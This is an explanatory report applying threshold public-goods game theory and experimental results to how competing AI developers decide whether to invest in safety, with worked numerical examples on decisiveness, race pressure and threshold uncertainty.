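# AI developers' safety investments when only near-decisive contributions matter

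## What makes a safety investment decisive

A safety investment is the money, staff time or computing power that a developer of advanced AI puts into making its systems less likely to cause serious harm. It may go to tests for dangerous abilities, security around the model, or alignment research, which tries to make a system pursue the goals its developers intended. Several companies are developing advanced AI at the same time, and a bad enough accident at one would hurt them all. So each developer does its own safety work, but the combined result affects everyone. Each developer also wants to build the next, better model before the others do. Researchers usually use game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to work out what self-interested developers would do in that position.

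Shared safety meets the two standard criteria for a public good that Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues give in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. Nobody can be excluded from it, and one party's benefit leaves no less for others, as with a stable climate. Public goods invite free riding, which means enjoying the benefit while others pay for it. A developer bears the full cost of its safety measures but captures only part of their value, so Blomquist and colleagues expect markets to supply too little safety.

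That is a reason for developers as a group to spend too little. Whether a particular developer spends anything depends on how effort turns into safety. In the most extreme case, the shared outcome switches from catastrophe to safety when total effort reaches a threshold. Let $s_i$ be the effort of developer $i$, $S$ the total effort of all $n$ developers, and $T$ the safety threshold. One more developer's effort changes nothing if the others already reach $T$, or if the total would still fall short. An effort is decisive (economists often say pivotal) when the shared outcome would have been different without it.

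Chen, Tao and Yu (2021), in *Cooperation in Threshold Public Projects with Binary Actions*, study this situation using the example of a town that will open a museum if residents donate enough collectibles. Each resident gives everything or nothing. A resident's best response is the choice that leaves her best off, given what the others do. The residents' choices form a Nash equilibrium when each is a best response to the rest. Chen and colleagues prove that donating is a best response only if the museum would open with the resident's donation but not without it.

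A resident may still withhold a contribution that is decisive. In one example, a museum needs collectibles worth 10 to open. Three residents each own collectibles worth 2 and a fourth owns 9, so the museum cannot open without her. But she would get back only half of what the town collects, at most 7.5 (half of 15), in return for giving up 9, so she keeps her collection and the museum doesn't open.

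### The central rule

A developer rarely knows exactly what its rivals will do or where the threshold lies, so it has to work with probabilities. Let $v$ be the value of safety to one developer, $c$ the cost of a unit of effort, and $S_{-i}$ the total effort of everyone else. Without its own effort the developer can expect $v \times \Pr(S_{-i} \ge T)$. With the effort it can expect $v \times \Pr(S_{-i} + s_i \ge T)$, minus the cost $c\,s_i$. Subtract one from the other, and the effort pays if

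$$v \times \Pr(S_{-i} < T \le S_{-i} + s_i) \;\ge\; c\,s_i .$$

In words: invest if the value of safety to you, times the probability that your effort is decisive, is at least the cost.

This rule leaves worthwhile safety work undone. Suppose five developers each value avoiding a catastrophe at \$10 billion, and one of them is considering a safety project that costs \$200 million. It will fund the project only if it sees at least a 2 percent chance that the project tips the outcome. The five together have \$50 billion at stake, so a 0.4 percent chance would justify the cost to the group. If the chance is 1 percent, the project is worth \$500 million to the group but only \$100 million to the developer that would have to pay for it, so nobody funds it. The gap is even wider for the public, because $v$ includes only the developer's own losses.

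Whether a safety investment is worthwhile depends on the probability that it will be decisive. If all developers know the threshold and each other's plans, that probability is either 0 or 1. If they are uncertain about either, an investment could be decisive across a range of total investment levels.

### Near the threshold, or near a rival

Either side of the inequality can depend on how close two quantities are, and the two cases are easy to confuse. On the left side, a safety investment is likely to be decisive when total safety effort is near the threshold, which raises the return on safety.

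On the right stands the cost, and a developer in a race pays more than the invoice. Chips and researchers that work on safety are not improving the product, so the developer also gives up some of its chance of winning. How much it gives up depends on how close its rivals are in capability. Take the \$200 million project again and add a prize of \$20 billion for the developer that comes out ahead. If the field is spread out, the project might cut the developer's chance of winning by a tenth of a percentage point, which adds \$20 million to the bill. If a rival is level, it might cut the chance by three points, which adds \$600 million. The developer now needs an 8 percent chance of being decisive, where 2.2 percent would have done in the spread-out field. (The sum leaves out that a prize is worth little after a catastrophe.)

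*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) uses "more decisive races" to mean races in which small performance leads matter a lot. "Decisive" there describes the race and is unrelated to a decisive contribution to safety. If anything, it suggests the opposite.

The forum post *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* considers an extreme version of the capability tie. Two players with equal resources split them between safety and capabilities, and whoever spends more on capabilities wins outright. A player who is slightly behind can take the whole prize by moving a little of its budget from safety to capabilities, with almost no loss of safety. The other player can then do the same. This pressure arises because a tiny difference in spending decides who wins. If luck also affects the outcome, so that spending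 slightly more only slightly improves the odds, each player has to weigh a small gain against a small loss, and the balance sometimes favours safety.

An early and influential race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman has a similar threshold. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model, in which each firm can cut safety to raise its chance of finishing first. When the firms know each other's capabilities, the winner's choice of safety depends on the capability gap between the top two firms.

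Total safety effort may be just short of what is needed to prevent a catastrophe while the leading developers are nearly tied. A safety project is then most likely to prevent the catastrophe, but also most likely to make the developer that undertakes it lose the race. So knowing that a small effort could be decisive isn't enough to determine a developer's incentives. One also has to know whether it would decide if a catastrophe happens, who wins the race, or both.

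### Whether AI safety has a threshold at all

Some defences either work or fail. For example, security around a model either prevents its theft or doesn't, and an alignment method may work on systems up to some level of ability but fail on more capable ones.

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, compares AI development with the building of the first atomic bomb. Physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, and Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, said that he would not proceed if the chance was above roughly three in a million. Polborn calls that precision "pure fantasy". In any one simulation the atmosphere either ignites or does not, and the real doubt was whether the physicists had the right simulation. Similarly, in Polborn's model of AI development, catastrophe follows if any developer exceeds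 a critical level of recklessness, and nobody knows that level beforehand.

Safety knowledge may reduce danger gradually, with no decisive threshold. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses a hazard rate, the chance per month of a catastrophe given that none has happened yet. In its illustrative calibration, each year of safety research at the normal rate multiplies the hazard at every later level of capability by about 0.36. The hazard keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, so there is no total at which developers have done enough. Real AI risk also comes in many kinds, and a defence that stops one may do nothing about another. Even if each kind has its own threshold, total risk falls roughly smoothly when there are many small thresholds.

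In Fudenberg and Koh's model (*Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, 2026), there is no risk while the most capable system stays at or below the level that current safety work can support. Above that level, the risk may jump at once or rise gradually from zero.

The disagreement matters less to the central rule than one might expect. If a project lowers the chance of catastrophe from 40 percent to 39 percent, it has a one-in-a-hundred chance of being decisive, whatever the mechanism. And when nobody knows where a threshold lies, the expected risk falls gradually as total effort rises, which is how Polborn treats it. If the threshold is sharp and well known, nearly all the value of extra effort falls within a narrow range of total effort, and a developer that expects the others to do far too little has no reason to do anything. That excuse is much weaker when risk falls gradually. These models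 don't establish which description fits AI, and different hazards could easily fit different ones.

In AI policy, "threshold" also means a level of dangerous ability in a model. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) discusses the capability thresholds that companies publish. A company's model can cross one without anyone knowing whether total safety effort is sufficient.

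### Spending on safety and holding back speed

Two bodies of theory are relevant to the problem, and they have developed mostly separately. Work on threshold public goods concerns when people will jointly contribute to something that needs a minimum total. The games it studies are usually small and concrete, and the players have no rival to beat. In *Avatar Exposure and Strategic Coordination in Virtual Reality* (2026), for example, two participants with 56 items each must together recycle 84. Neither can reach the total alone, so a participant who expects the other to contribute nothing would expect her own effort to be wasted.

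In many models of AI races, developers never choose how much to spend on safety. Fudenberg and Koh's two firms choose only how fast to develop, and safety advances at a steady rate whatever they do. Gan's labs choose what share of their computing power goes to capability research, while safety gets a fixed 5 percent. In *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), firms choose when to release a system. Players in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) choose a safe or an unsafe move each round. The safe move reduces the player's payoff and advances them 1 step, while the unsafe move advances them 1.5 steps. The added risk falls on the player who took it, so the game has no public good. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes the speed of safety learning as given and leaves chosen investment to companion work.

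This kind of restraint amounts to safety investment because it gives safety time to catch up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, if the leading capability is a distance $D$ above the supportable level and safety advances at rate $g$, a pause by both firms closes the gap after $D/g$ units of time. If safety advances at half the maximum speed of development, a gap of one unit takes two units of time to close.

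Gan's formulas allow a rough comparison between slowing down and spending more on safety. A lab that halves its research share, from 50 to 25 percent of its computing power, takes 22.1 months to get through the dangerous period instead of 18. With no extra safety spending, it finishes with about 23 percent more safety knowledge. To finish with that much in 18 months, it would have to raise its safety share from 5 percent to about 10.6 percent. These figures describe a scenario and are not estimates for any real lab.

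Slower development also means more months with dangerous systems in use, and in Gan's model, if time brings no new safety knowledge, delay can only add to that exposure. The balance also depends on how much safety research needs dedicated computing power. According to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), when most safety learning doesn't need it, spending more on that computing power adds little, while slowing down still gives all of that learning more time.

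Restraint in Polborn's model also differs from spending in that it costs no money and only lowers a developer's chance of winning. The lost share of the prize therefore replaces $c\,s_i$ on the right-hand side of the central rule.

In a few models, developers pay for safety directly. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) is the closest to the present problem. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance, which raises its chance of winning, and safety, which lowers the chance that it causes a disaster for all. In the paper's main case, the world is safe only if every developer avoids disaster, so their separate probabilities of doing so are multiplied. If two developers are each 80 percent safe, the world is 64 percent safe. If one of them reaches 90 percent, the total rises to 72 percent, so its extra effort has an 8 percent chance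 of being decisive. If the rival were only 50 percent safe, the same improvement would raise the total from 40 to 45 percent. A developer's safety effort is therefore worth more when its rival is careful. If safety depended instead on total effort reaching a threshold, a careful rival could make that effort redundant. The model has no such threshold, and risk falls smoothly as developers spend more on safety.

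Other papers that model direct spending on safety are less closely related. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and the probability of doom falls as safety rises. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models the maker of a general-purpose model and the specialists who adapt it, each of whom invests in safety above a legal minimum. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), a provider and its business customers in a supply chain pay for safety to cut their own costs.

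Nobody seems to have published a model in which competing AI developers spend directly on safety towards a shared threshold. Chen and colleagues model spending towards a threshold, but without a race. Polborn's model includes both a race and a threshold, but with restraint instead of spending. Jensen and colleagues model spending in a race with no threshold. Predictions about decisive safety spending by AI developers therefore have to combine results from models with different assumptions, and they are less certain than the theorems they start from.

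## A known threshold: enough effort or none

In a simple example, three labs all know that safety requires a total effort of $T = 12$. A unit of effort costs 1, and each lab values safety at $v = 8$. Safety is therefore worth 24 to the labs together and costs 12, so a single owner of all three would pay for it. Labs with separate budgets might not, because each lab's best choice depends on what the other two spend.

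| The other two spend | The lab's best effort | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| less than 4 | 0 | closing the gap would cost more than 8 |
| more than 4 but less than 12 | exactly the shortfall | closing the gap costs less than 8 |
| 12 or more | 0 | the labs are already safe |

Suppose each lab spends 4. A lab that cuts its spending to 3 saves 1 but loses 8, because the total drops to 11 and the catastrophe happens. A lab that raises its spending to 5 spends an extra 1 for safety it already had. No lab gains by changing its spending alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium, and each lab has a net gain of 4. The same reasoning applies to a split of 8, 4 and 0, and to every other split of exactly 12 in which no lab spends more than 8. In whole units there are 61 such splits.

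Spending nothing is also an equilibrium. If the other two labs spend zero, a lab would have to pay the full 12 for something worth 8 to it, so it spends zero too. All three then suffer a catastrophe they could have prevented for half of what safety is worth to them combined.

No other total can last. If the labs spend 13, any contributing lab can spend less and still be safe. If they spend 11, the catastrophe happens anyway, and every contributor would have done better to keep its money.

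More generally, both outcomes are equilibria when

$$\frac{cT}{n} \;\le\; v \;\le\; cT ,$$

which here means any $v$ from 4 to 12. Below 4, safety costs more than it is worth to all three labs combined. Above 12, a single lab would pay the whole bill if nobody else did. Adding labs lowers the bottom of this range and leaves the top where it is, so new entrants make success affordable at lower values of $v$ without ever removing the zero-contribution equilibrium.

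Bagnoli and Lipman (1989), in *Provision of Public Goods*, derived the equilibria in which residents successfully fund a streetlight. Their result goes against the usual expectation that free riding leaves public goods underfunded. Normally, a person who gives a dollar less loses only her small share of what it would have bought. When contributions only just meet a threshold, giving a dollar less loses her the whole streetlight, so she has enough reason to pay.

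That incentive depends on getting nothing when the total falls short. In another of their examples, two residents each value a first streetlight at 1 and a second at 0.7. One light costs 1 and two cost 2.3. The second light adds 1.3 to the cost and 1.4 to the pair's benefit, so they should build both. But if their contributions add up to 2.3, at least one of them is paying more than 1. She can take back 1, keep the first light and lose only the second, which she values at 0.7. The same could happen among labs if 9 units of effort gave most of the protection that 12 would give. Each lab would be tempted to cut its share, and the total would settle below the best level for the group.

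### Yes-or-no investments

Some safety measures are all-or-nothing, such as holding back a release for another round of testing. In *Participation and the Provision of Discrete Public Goods*, Palfrey and Rosenthal (1984) studied games in which each player makes a fixed contribution or none, and the group gets the good if enough players contribute.

Suppose safety requires two of the three labs to invest, at a cost of 2 each, and is still worth 8 to each lab. If exactly two invest, each is decisive, so neither wants to stop, and the third has no reason to join. Palfrey and Rosenthal proved that having the efficient number of contributors is always an equilibrium in such games. Having no contributors is also an equilibrium here, since one investment alone achieves nothing.

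The labs still have to settle which two will pay. An investor ends up with 6 and the lab that stays out with 8, so each would like to be the one that stays out. If they can't agree on roles, each has to guess what the others will do. Let $p$ be the probability that any given lab invests. A lab is decisive if exactly one of the other two invests, which happens with probability $2p(1-p)$. It is indifferent between investing and staying out when that probability equals the cost divided by the value:

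$$2p(1-p) = \frac{2}{8} = \frac{1}{4}.$$

The solutions are $p \approx 0.15$ and $p \approx 0.85$. Economists call these mixed equilibria, because each lab chooses between its two options at random. $p$ can also stand for a lab's estimate of the probability that a rival will invest, which doesn't require any lab to choose at random. The labs are safe when at least two invest, which has probability $3p^2(1-p) + p^3$. This is about 0.06 at the lower solution and 0.94 at the higher one.

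At either solution, a lab's investment is decisive one time in four. There is a 73 percent chance that it is futile because neither of the other labs invests, if each lab invests with probability 0.15, or that it is redundant because both of them do, if the probability is 0.85.

Nöldeke and Peña (2020), in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, point out that the lower solution is unstable under the standard dynamics of evolutionary game theory, in which choices that earn more become more common. Suppose the labs start at $p = 0.2$. An investment is then decisive with probability 0.32, above the 0.25 needed to justify the cost, so investing becomes more common until $p$ reaches 0.85. If they start at 0.1, the probability is only 0.18, and investing dies out. The lower solution is therefore a fairly low tipping point. The labs end up mostly safe if each begins with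 more than about a 15 percent chance of investing.

Higher costs make this much harder. If investing costs 3.6 instead of 2, the tipping point rises to 0.34 and the stable solution falls to 0.66, where the labs are safe only 73 percent of the time. Above a cost of 4 the equation has no solution, because no value of $p$ makes a lab decisive more than half the time, so if the labs can't agree on roles, nobody invests. At a cost just above 4, two labs that had agreed to invest would still both want to do so, since each would get something worth 8.

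### When one investor is enough

Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, studied the case in which a single volunteer can provide the good for everyone. Zero contribution by all is then no longer an equilibrium, because if no other lab acts, a lab gains by paying 2 to get 8. But each lab would rather have another one do it.

With $n$ labs, one lab's effort is decisive only if all the others stay out. Write $r$ for the cost of investing divided by its value, here 1/4. A lab is indifferent when $(1-p)^{n-1} = r$, so the probability that nobody acts is

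$$(1-p)^n = r^{\,n/(n-1)} .$$

With three labs, each acts half the time, and the probability that nobody acts is 0.125. With ten labs, each acts only 14 percent of the time, and the probability that nobody acts rises to about 0.21, approaching 0.25 as the number of labs grows. Diekmann connects this with diffusion of responsibility, psychologists' term for the tendency of people to leave an emergency to other bystanders. Each lab's expected payoff is 6 at any group size, the same as if it paid for safety itself, so on average it gains nothing from the possibility that another lab will pay.

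People in experiments follow only part of this prediction. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer’s Dilemma*, varied group size and found that individuals volunteered less often in larger groups. But groups with no volunteer became rarer as size increased, while the theory predicts they should become more common. A model that adds random noise to people's choices can account for this. In a large group, even a small chance that each person volunteers against their own interest makes it likely that somebody will.

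Some people also want to be the one who helps. In *Let Me, or Let George?*, Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017) gave all but one member of a group a \$10 bonus. Any of the others could give up \$1 (\$4 in some sessions) so that the member without a bonus got nearly as much, and only one volunteer was needed. Depending on the cost and on whether the group would learn who had paid, between 15 and 36 percent of participants volunteered as soon as they could. Bergstrom and colleagues conclude that such people can overcome the free-rider problem unless the task needs widespread participation.

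If each of ten labs had an independent 15 percent chance of acting regardless of the others, at least one would act 80 percent of the time, at least two 46 percent of the time, and six or more about once in 700 tries. There is also less reason to expect such generosity from a lab than from a person giving up a dollar, because a company answers to investors.

### Adding more labs

Nöldeke and Peña prove that larger groups also do worse when a project needs more than one contributor. They keep the required number fixed, let the group grow and look at the best equilibrium in which all players behave alike. Each player's probability of contributing falls, and so do the expected payoff and the chance of success. The drop in each player's probability of contributing always outweighs the benefit of having more potential contributors.

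With the same cost and value as before, the probability that the labs are safe in this equilibrium works out as follows.

| Number of labs | One investor is enough | Two investors are needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| very many | 0.75 | 0.63 |

Three labs do better when two of them have to invest than when one is enough, because a lab is less inclined to leave the work to the others when most of the group is needed. With ten labs, this advantage is gone.

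The chance of success can also drop abruptly to zero as the number of players grows. Nöldeke and Peña give an example in which success requires six contributors and contributing costs a fifth of the value of success. With up to 22 players, an equilibrium with some contributions exists. With 23 players, even the most favourable probability of contributing makes a player decisive only 19.9 percent of the time, just below the 20 percent needed. The chance of success falls from about 47 percent with 22 players to zero with 23.

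Only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, so the relevant rows of the table are those for small groups. The results also assume that players are identical and can't sort themselves into contributors and non-contributors. Nöldeke and Peña note that this fails when the same players meet repeatedly, since they can then respond to each other's past actions. AI labs know each other well and could settle into a pattern where the same two always contribute, and a new entrant might not change it. The formulas fit better when a hazard is new and no lab has a reputation for dealing with it.

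### Which equilibrium gets played

The 12-unit game has 61 successful splits, which makes it hard for the labs to agree on one. Every lab wants the total to reach 12, but each would like the others to pay more of it. If each of the three labs spends 3 and counts on the others for the remaining 9, the total is only 9, and the labs lose their money and still suffer the catastrophe. Bagnoli and Lipman compare the contribution game to John Nash's bargaining game, in which players each demand a share of a sum and get nothing if the demands are incompatible. Here the sum is also 12, the amount by which the value of safety exceeds its cost. Paying 4 each is an obvious compromise for three identical labs, but there is no obvious split for labs with different budgets and fears.

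Even labs that agree on how to split the cost have to trust each other to pay. A lab that spends 4 gets 8 back only if both of the others also spend their 4, so it needs at least a 50 percent chance that both will. If the other two decide independently, it must be about 71 percent confident that each will pay. A lab that gives each of them a 50 percent chance of paying would expect to get back only 2 of the 4 it spent, so it keeps its money.

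Myatt and Wallace (2005), in *Production Targets and Free Disposal in the Private Provision of Public Goods*, turn this worry into a prediction. In their model, one player at a time reconsiders its contribution. It usually picks the better option and sometimes makes a mistake. Over a long period, play spends the most time in the state with the highest value of

$$\psi = \text{benefit to one player} - \text{total cost to all players}.$$

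In the 12-unit game, $\psi$ is $8 - 12 = -4$ when the labs succeed and 0 when nobody spends anything, so failure is the normal state. In the yes-or-no game with two investors, $\psi$ is $8 - 4 = 4$ when they succeed, so success is the normal state.

If a choice becomes about 2.7 times as likely for each unit by which its payoff exceeds the alternative's, labs choosing between 4 and 0 in the 12-unit game would be safe about 2 percent of the time, compared with about 99 percent in the yes-or-no game.

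$\psi$ counts one lab's benefit against every lab's costs, so a project can be well worth doing for the group and still fail the test that $\psi$ be positive. When effort has a constant unit cost and a lab can buy as much as it likes, $\psi$ is positive only if one lab would be willing to pay for everything by itself. So whenever the 12-unit game has both a successful and a zero-contribution equilibrium, the model favours zero contribution or, at best, a tie. The yes-or-no game is an exception because success needs two investments and each lab can make only one. Zero contribution is therefore an equilibrium even though one lab's benefit would cover the cost of both investments.

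Myatt and Wallace suggest lowering an overambitious target until the good equilibrium passes the test. A committee can lower its quorum, but labs can't choose how much work would make a dangerous system safe.

Bagnoli and Lipman reach a much more hopeful conclusion for a game in which players get their money back if the total falls short. Suppose two residents each value a streetlight at 0.6, and the light costs 1. Neither gains by offering 0.6 or more, so each can expect the other to offer less than that. An offer of 0.4 or less therefore can't get the light built. A larger offer might, and it is refunded if it doesn't. Both residents therefore offer more than 0.4, which rules out the equilibria in which they build nothing. Bagnoli and Lipman prove that the same kind of reasoning rules out failure in any group that values the light at more than its cost. They assume that everyone knows everyone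 else's valuation, and they warn that people may contribute too little otherwise.

The refund explains much of the disagreement between the two predictions. Safety work usually has no refund, because a lab can't recover the computing power and researchers' time it has used, so the risk of wasted effort matters more to labs than to residents making pledges. But Myatt and Wallace's model may underestimate the chance that labs that talk will cooperate. It allows only one player to move at a time, so the group can leave the zero state only through a run of mistakes. Three labs that agreed to go from 0 to 4 together would each gain 4, and none would want to go back.

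Labs can easily find a successful arrangement when each can contribute any amount, because one exists whenever their combined valuations cover the cost. Chen and colleagues show that the problem becomes hard when labs are unequal and each must give everything or nothing. Deciding whether a successful equilibrium exists is then NP-complete, so there is no known method that is fast for every large group, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The proof shows that such a method would also solve the well-known problem of deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two equal-sized groups with the same sum.

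Chen and colleagues also identify an easy case, in which every player would get back at least what it gives when the project only just succeeds. Any successful group that needs all its members is then an equilibrium. One can find such a group by adding players until their total contribution is large enough, then dropping anyone whose contribution isn't needed. The museum example doesn't meet the condition, because the owner of the collectibles worth 9 would get back less than they give.

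The computation is a minor obstacle for AI labs, because five labs can form only 32 groups of contributors, few enough to check by hand. But the labs would also need to know each other's budgets and how much each would lose in a catastrophe, and competitors have reasons to keep both private.

### Experiments with a known threshold

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) tested whether groups could reach a known target when missing it put everyone's money at risk. Each group had six people with €40 each and a shared target of €120. In each of ten rounds, a participant could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the group reached the target, everyone kept what they hadn't contributed. If it fell short, they lost that money with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 percent, depending on the version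 of the game.

The incentives in the three versions were very different. Each person's fair share was €20, so the choice between success and giving up looked like this:

| Chance of losing the money if the group fails | Each person's money if all pay €20 | Expected money if nobody pays |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 |

Only the 90 percent version resembles the three-lab game. Success is far better for everyone, but no one can reach €120 alone, so everyone paying nothing is also an equilibrium. In the 10 percent version, a group that cares only about money should not try to reach the target.

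Most groups missed the target, and even when the chance of loss was 90 percent only about half reached it, according to the summary in *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*. The participants knew the target and had ten rounds to reach it. The 90 percent result falls between the two theoretical predictions. Success was worth at most €36 to any one participant and cost the group €120, so a rough application of Myatt and Wallace's test would predict failure nearly every time. If people reliably found the efficient equilibrium, nearly every group would have succeeded.

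Later experiments changed the conditions one at a time. *Resource heterogeneity* repeated the 90 percent version, then gave the six participants different starting sums, from €20 to €60. It found that effort was unfairly distributed. *When Fairness Is Not Enough* likewise reports that poorer participants contributed disproportionately. So inequality can affect who pays as well as whether the group succeeds, and a smaller AI lab might contribute more than its fair share to safety.

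*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* tested groups of 3, 7 and 11 people, again with a group target of 20 units per person. Allowing some groups a minimal form of communication was enough to reverse their inaction. One would expect this if many groups fail because people doubt each other rather than because they are unwilling to pay.

Participants succeeded far more often in the experiment reported in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*. They also faced a dangerous threshold, and fear of crossing it made collective action to avoid it "virtually assured". This held even when they were unsure how bad the consequences would be, but cooperation collapsed when they were unsure where the threshold lay.

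## An uncertain threshold and the odds of tipping the outcome

No AI lab knows how much safety work is enough. Suppose the three labs still value safety at 8 each and pay 1 per unit of effort, but know only that the threshold $T$ is somewhere around 12. A lab can no longer calculate the shortfall and fill it exactly, so it has to estimate how likely one more unit is to tip the outcome.

Let $F(S)$ be the probability that a total of $S$ is enough, and let $f(S)$ be the slope of $F$ at that total, which is the probability density of the threshold. Lab $i$ can expect a payoff of $vF(S) - c\,s_i$. One more small unit of effort raises the first term by $v f(S)$ and costs $c$, so a lab that is investing stops where

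$$v\,f(S) = c .$$

The left side is the value of safety times the chance that the threshold lies exactly where the last unit was spent. If $T$ is equally likely to be anywhere from 10 to 14, each unit in that range has a one-in-four chance of tipping the outcome. That chance is worth 2 to a lab and the unit costs 1, so a lab that could count on the others to reach 10 would keep spending until the total reached 14.

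If the density is bell-shaped, two totals can satisfy the condition, but labs stop only at the higher one. At the lower total the density is still rising, so the next unit is worth more than it costs and a lab should keep investing. At the higher total the density is falling, so the next unit is worth less than it costs, and the second-order condition $v f'(S) < 0$ holds. Labs also stop before safety is certain, because the last bit of certainty costs more than it is worth to any one of them. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about volunteers whose chance of success rises smoothly with effort.

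If the threshold $T$ is normally distributed with mean 12 and standard deviation 1, its density equals 1/8 at totals of 10.5 and 13.5, so investment stops at 13.5, where the labs are safe with probability 94 percent. They spend 1.5 units more than the average threshold because the added safety is cheap. Investing nothing remains an equilibrium, since a lab acting alone would have to spend 13.5 for a benefit it values at about 7.5.

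With a standard deviation of 4, the density peaks at just under 0.1, below 1/8. A unit of effort therefore returns at most 0.80 to the lab making it, whatever the other labs do, so the only equilibrium is zero effort. But the three labs together value safety at 24, and if they decided jointly, they would add effort until $24 f(S) = 1$, at a total of 17.3. This would give them a 91 percent chance of safety and leave them about 4.5 better off after costs.

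| Standard deviation of $T$ | Highest equilibrium total | Chance of safety | Total the labs would choose jointly | Chance of safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 100% | 12 | 100% |
| 1 | 13.5 | 94% | 14.1 | 98% |
| 2 | 13.9 | 83% | 15.5 | 96% |
| 4 | 0 | 0.1% | 17.3 | 91% |

Investment collapses at a standard deviation of about 2.8, before the peak of the density drops below 1/8. At a standard deviation of 3, the last unit invested would still be worth its cost at a total of 13.1. But each lab has to pay for its whole share, about 4.4, which raises the chance of safety from 14 to 64 percent. That increase is worth only 4.0 to the lab, so it would rather spend nothing.

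### When efforts reinforce or replace each other

One lab's spending changes what another lab's spending is worth. With a standard deviation of 1, the value of one more unit to a lab depends on what the others have already spent:

| The others have spent | One more unit raises the chance of safety by | Value to the lab |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2 points | 0.17 |
| 11 | 34 points | 2.73 |
| 14 | 2 points | 0.17 |

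Below the peak of the density, effort by one lab makes effort by the others more worthwhile, so a lab that cuts back gives its rivals a reason to cut back too. Economists call such efforts strategic complements. Above the peak, one lab's effort substitutes for the others'. If one lab adds a unit when the total is already 13.5, the others gain by removing one unit between them, and the total returns to 13.5.

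For the same reason, adding labs does not raise the total investment. The condition $v f(S) = c$ includes the value of safety to one lab and the cost of a unit, but not the number of labs. If a fourth lab joins, the total stays at 13.5 and each lab invests 3.4 instead of 4.5, although the best total for the four together would now be 14.3. New labs can help only by making each share small enough to be worth paying. At a standard deviation of 3, three labs can't sustain any investment, but five can, at about 2.6 each.

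Similarly, for smooth public goods, *On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) shows that a small redistribution of wealth among contributors leaves the total contribution unchanged. Moving part of one lab's safety budget to another would likewise change how much each lab pays but leave the total at 13.5.

The example relies on the labs being identical. If one lab valued safety at 9 instead of 8, it would keep spending until the total reached 13.6, beyond the point where the other two want to stop. They would cut their spending to zero, leaving the first lab with a bill larger than the benefit, so the arrangement would not hold. A limit on what each lab can spend, or a unit cost that rises as a lab runs out of good projects, would prevent this. The lab with the most to lose would then pay more than the others.

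### More uncertainty can raise or lower effort

Nitzan and Romano (1990), in *Private provision of a discrete public good with uncertain cost*, showed that the efficient equilibrium of the known-threshold game often disappears when the threshold is uncertain, so every equilibrium provides too little. For some distributions this happens with arbitrarily little uncertainty, and it always happens with enough uncertainty.

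*Private Information in the BBV Model of Public Goods* (Barbieri and Malueg, 2014) restates a version of the model in which players pay only if the project goes ahead, whereas AI labs pay either way. With such a refund, three labs facing a standard deviation of 4 would pledge 11.2 in total instead of zero, for a 42 percent chance of safety. If they decided jointly, they would pledge 14.7, for a 75 percent chance. In this example, the refund therefore keeps contributions from falling to zero, but the labs still contribute too little.

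McBride (2004), in *Discrete Public Goods under Threshold Uncertainty*, studied yes-or-no contributions, without refunds, and asked what happens as uncertainty grows. The answer depends on how valuable the good is. Take five players and a threshold that is either known to be 3, equally likely to be 2, 3 or 4, or equally likely to be anything from 1 to 5. This is how many players contribute in the best equilibrium:

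| Cost divided by value | Threshold is 3 | Threshold is 2 to 4 | Threshold is 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Uncertainty about the threshold lowers the peak of its probability density and raises the tails. Players who value the good highly are willing to contribute for a fairly small chance of being decisive, so they contribute more in case the threshold is high. Players who value it less stop contributing because no contribution has a large enough chance of being decisive. In the middle row, a little uncertainty raises contributions, but more uncertainty eliminates them.

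Greater uncertainty about the threshold can lead labs to contribute more and still leave them less likely to be safe. If the three labs valued safety at 16 each, raising the threshold's standard deviation from 1 to 4 would raise their total contribution from 13.9 to 15.9 but lower their chance of safety from 97 to 83 percent. The zero-contribution equilibrium would also return. At a standard deviation of 1, one lab would pay the whole total if the others contributed nothing, but at 4 it would be paying 15.9 for a chance of safety worth 13.3 to it.

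### Experiments with uncertain thresholds

In *Threshold uncertainty in discrete public good games*, McBride (2010) tested these predictions on students at the University of California, Los Angeles. The computer sorted them into new groups of five each round, usually for 30 rounds. Each student had one token to keep or spend. If enough of the group spent theirs, every member received 3 tokens in some sessions and 6 in others. Students couldn't communicate. Before choosing, they reported how likely they thought it was that 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 others would spend their tokens.

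| Value of the good | Threshold | Predicted contributors | Average contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 2.70 |
| 3 | 1 to 5 | 0 | 2.50 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 3.44 |
| 6 | 2 to 4 | 4 | 3.48 |
| 6 | 1 to 5 | 5 | 3.49 |

The averages move in the predicted directions, but by far less than the theory implies. In the seven sessions in which McBride changed the threshold range midway, contributions moved in the predicted direction in four and in the opposite direction in three.

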